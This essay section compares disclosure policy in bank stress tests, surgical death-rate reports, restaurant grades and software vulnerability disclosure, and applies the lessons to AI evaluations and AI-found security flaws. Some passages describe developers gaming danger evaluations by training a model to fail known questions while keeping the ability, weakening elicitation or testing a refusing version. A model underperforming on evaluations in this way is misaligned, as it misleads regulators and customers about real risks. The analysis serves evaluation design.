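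### Publishing the test itself

Regulators must also decide whether to tell banks how a stress test works before they take it. In Leitner and Williams's model, from *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, banks game the test if they know the regulator's method, but if they don't, they may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce that fear by making a secret test easier, but revealing part of the method may still be best if banks are keen to take risks or if a shortage of capital does little damage.

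US policy has moved towards openness. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) invited comments on the models behind its test. Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm, explains that the Federal Reserve would publish draft scenarios by 15 October of the year before each test, allow at least 30 days for comments, and document its models by 15 May of the test year. The Federal Reserve (2026) then voted to keep banks' current capital requirements until 2027, so that it could base new ones on models that reflect the comments.

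Tests are easier to game in AI than in banking. A bank that wants a better result generally has to change its loans or its capital, and those changes at least show in its accounts. A developer with the exact questions can train a model to fail them while leaving the underlying ability intact. Secrecy can also do harm here, because a developer that doesn't know which abilities the evaluator of a biology test considers dangerous may remove ones that medical researchers need. An evaluator could publish the threat model, the grading rules and a few sample questions, and write new questions for each test.

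### Surgeons who avoid sick patients

New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. No adjustment captures everything a surgeon can see, so surgeons can lower their published death rate by turning away patients who are sicker than their records show.

Suppose a surgeon could operate on 120 patients. Of the 100 who are fairly healthy, 1% would die with surgery. Of the 20 who are very sick, 15% would die with surgery and 30% without it. If the surgeon operates on all 120, four die, a death rate of 3.3%. If the surgeon turns the very sick patients away, the published death rate falls to 1%, but six of the patients turned away die and total deaths rise to seven.

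*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found evidence of this behaviour by comparing elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. After publication began, hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania performed bypass surgery on healthier patients than before, relative to other states. Publication also made sicker patients more likely to go to hospitals suited to treating them, but on balance costs rose and sicker patients did worse. Other researchers had reported falling death rates among New York's surgical patients, but those rates would also fall if hospitals operated on fewer sick people. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by following everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons couldn't select who was in that group.

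An AI developer under pressure to publish low danger scores can choose tests that are less likely to reveal dangerous capabilities, much as a surgeon can choose easier patients. It can also put little effort into elicitation, give the model fewer attempts, or test a version that refuses most requests. These choices lower the scores without changing the model. A surgeon who avoids difficult patients directly denies them treatment, whereas weak testing does harm by leading customers and regulators to take too few precautions.

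The study also suggests a remedy. A regulator could judge developers on a group of tests that they can't select. For example, an outside laboratory could draw tasks at random from a confidential pool and set the minimum effort for elicitation. Developers could still influence the results somewhat by training models on similar tasks. Fair comparisons of safeguards could also help the hospitals and banks with the most to lose choose the best-protected models, just as the sicker patients in the study moved to more suitable hospitals.

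### The restaurant grades that seemed to work

For years, the best-known example of simple public grades working was in Los Angeles County. In 1998, the county began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene inspection results as letter grades. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers favoured restaurants with better grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California.

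*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) added more hospital records and data on illnesses that doctors must report by law. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California before the grades appeared. Illness then fell back across the region, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading, so the 20% fall can't be credited to the grades. Restaurants may still have become somewhat cleaner, or customers may have chosen more carefully, but the reanalysis removes the main evidence that either change kept people out of hospital.

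Anyone judging the effect of AI disclosure laws could make the same mistake, because legislators often act after a run of bad incidents. If AI break-ins become rarer in 2027, part of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually bad 2026. A fair test would need several years of earlier data and a comparison with developers or countries that the new rules don't cover. That comparison will be hard to find when the same few models are sold worldwide.

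*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Ho also co-wrote, examines rules on disclosing training data. It describes three gaps: the required information may not serve the law's purpose, it may go unchecked, and it may not change what developers do. The second gap is especially wide for training data, because nobody can discover by questioning a model whether the people whose data trained it consented. Outsiders have a better chance of checking claims about a public model's capabilities, since they can run their own tests. The third gap applies to both kinds of disclosure, and the restaurant grades show how hard it is to measure.

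### How long to keep a software flaw secret

Attackers can read any published report of a software flaw. A person who finds a flaw can instead tell only the vendor, the company that makes the software, which can then fix the flaw with a patch. Publishing at once warns users that they are exposed, but it also shows attackers how to exploit the flaw. If the finder never publishes, the vendor may delay the patch, because its customers bear much of the damage from an attack.

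In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) analyse a coordinator that sets a deadline for publication and a vendor that then decides when to patch. The best deadline is long enough to write a patch but short enough to put pressure on the vendor. As a simplified example, suppose a patch that is ready after *w* weeks costs the vendor $100,000/*w*, so a faster patch costs more. Attacks cost users $1,000 a week while the flaw is secret and $20,000 a week once it is public but unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of those losses, and a patch ends them immediately.

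| When the finder publishes | When the vendor patches | Total cost to vendor and users |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 weeks | $25,000 |
| After 10 weeks | 10 weeks | $20,000 |
| After 2 weeks | 4.5 weeks | $74,000 |
| At once | 4.5 weeks | $112,000 |

The ten-week deadline works because the vendor meets it, so the flaw is never public without a fix. In practice, the usual deadline is now 90 days, sometimes with 30 more.

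Data on real software flaws support the idea that vendors patch a flaw sooner once it is published. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that a vendor that hadn't yet patched a flaw was almost two and a half times as likely to patch it at any given moment after publication as before. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws. The study wasn't an experiment, and the flaws that people publish early may differ from the rest.

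The evidence on attacks is less straightforward. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that flaws with a published patch attracted more attacks on average than either secret flaws or published ones without a patch. Attacks spiked and then declined when a vendor patched a secret flaw, but fell at first when it patched one that was already public. The spike probably occurs because releasing a patch also discloses the flaw. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed, then target users who haven't installed the patch.

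The evidence of faster patches and more attacks also doesn't show whether disclosure makes software safer in the long run. A 2005 study by Eric Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and publishing flaws substantially improves software quality, perhaps because most programs contain so many flaws.

### Dangers that nobody can patch

The case for a deadline depends on whether the problem can be fixed, which varies among AI results. A jailbreak in a model that runs on the developer's own computers is much like a software flaw. The developer can block it for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install anything, so a short deadline makes sense.

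A dangerous capability is harder to remove than a software flaw. The developer can restrict or withdraw a model that it hosts, but it can't recall one whose weights people have already downloaded, and setting a disclosure deadline won't get those copies patched. Publication can then help only if it leads others to protect potential targets, for instance if companies that sell synthetic DNA start screening orders more strictly.

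Suppose the expected loss under secrecy is $1 million a week, or $52 million over a year. Publication raises the weekly loss to $3 million while defenders prepare, then lowers it to $500,000. If they need 10 weeks, the year's loss is $30 million plus $21 million, or $51 million, slightly less than under secrecy. If they need 20 weeks, it is $76 million. Warning the defenders privately before publication would capture most of the benefit at less risk, provided that they are few enough to reach and to trust.

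A published score helps attackers less when they can easily test the models themselves. An attacker looking for a model that can break into a program can try several in an afternoon and see which works. In biology, each attempt may take weeks of laboratory work and failure may be hard to interpret, so a ranking of models saves far more effort. The case for withholding detailed comparisons is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, at least for models that are already public.

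### When AI finds the flaws

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI undermines the conditions that make delayed publication work. Delay protects users if attackers don't already know about the flaw, if the vendor can patch it before others rediscover it, and if attackers need longer to learn from a patch than users need to install it. Anyone with access to AI models can now use them to find the same flaws cheaply, and the time from patch to working attack has shrunk from days or weeks to hours.

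In the earlier example, suppose attackers with AI raise the cost of a secret flaw from $1,000 to $10,000 a week. Even without a deadline, the vendor would now patch after 6.3 weeks, so the old ten-week deadline would have no effect. The best deadline would fall to about 4.5 weeks. Total costs would be $67,000 with that deadline and $79,000 without publication. Secrecy would still be better than publishing at once.

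Landolt and colleagues therefore move the decision about timing from the person who finds a flaw to the developer that releases the model. In their game, a defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work out an exploit from the patch. Each week, each side has some chance of completing its current step, and a more capable AI model raises that chance. The developer can release a new model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to the defender first.

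The expected time for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of success. For a single flaw, and leaving out attacks worked out from a patch, the paper's estimates imply these times when both sides have the same model:

| Model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| o4-mini | 23 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 weeks | 15 weeks |
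| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

Both sides get faster, but the attacker gains more and overtakes the defender at Opus 4.5. If the defender alone has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender ships a patch after 10 weeks and the attacker needs 12. In the full game, keeping the attacker one model behind cuts the defender's losses from 13.2 to 9.5, where 1 is the damage from one week's attack on completely unprotected users. The best head start is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two. Landolt and colleagues see Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a real example of such a head start. Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

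These numbers are much less solid than the stress-test data. GPT-5.1 played five simulated experts and estimated the weekly chances from benchmark scores. Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates and still found a head start best in 80% to 95% of cases for each new model, but that doesn't rule out an error shared by all five experts. They also had no data on how much a developer loses from delay, and they present the length of the head start as approximate.

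A bigger problem is that the game includes only one developer. A planned 24-week head start helps little if a rival releases a similar model within a few weeks, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.5. The game also assumes that the early users keep the model to themselves, which becomes less likely as the group grows.

A developer that gives defenders early access to a model can still publish the model's cyber score. The score gives attackers no tool while the model is withheld, and it can prompt defenders to clear their backlog of repairs before something similar reaches the public. Details of individual flaws can help attackers, so publishing them should normally wait for a patch, though for less than the usual 90 days if other models are likely to find the same flaws.
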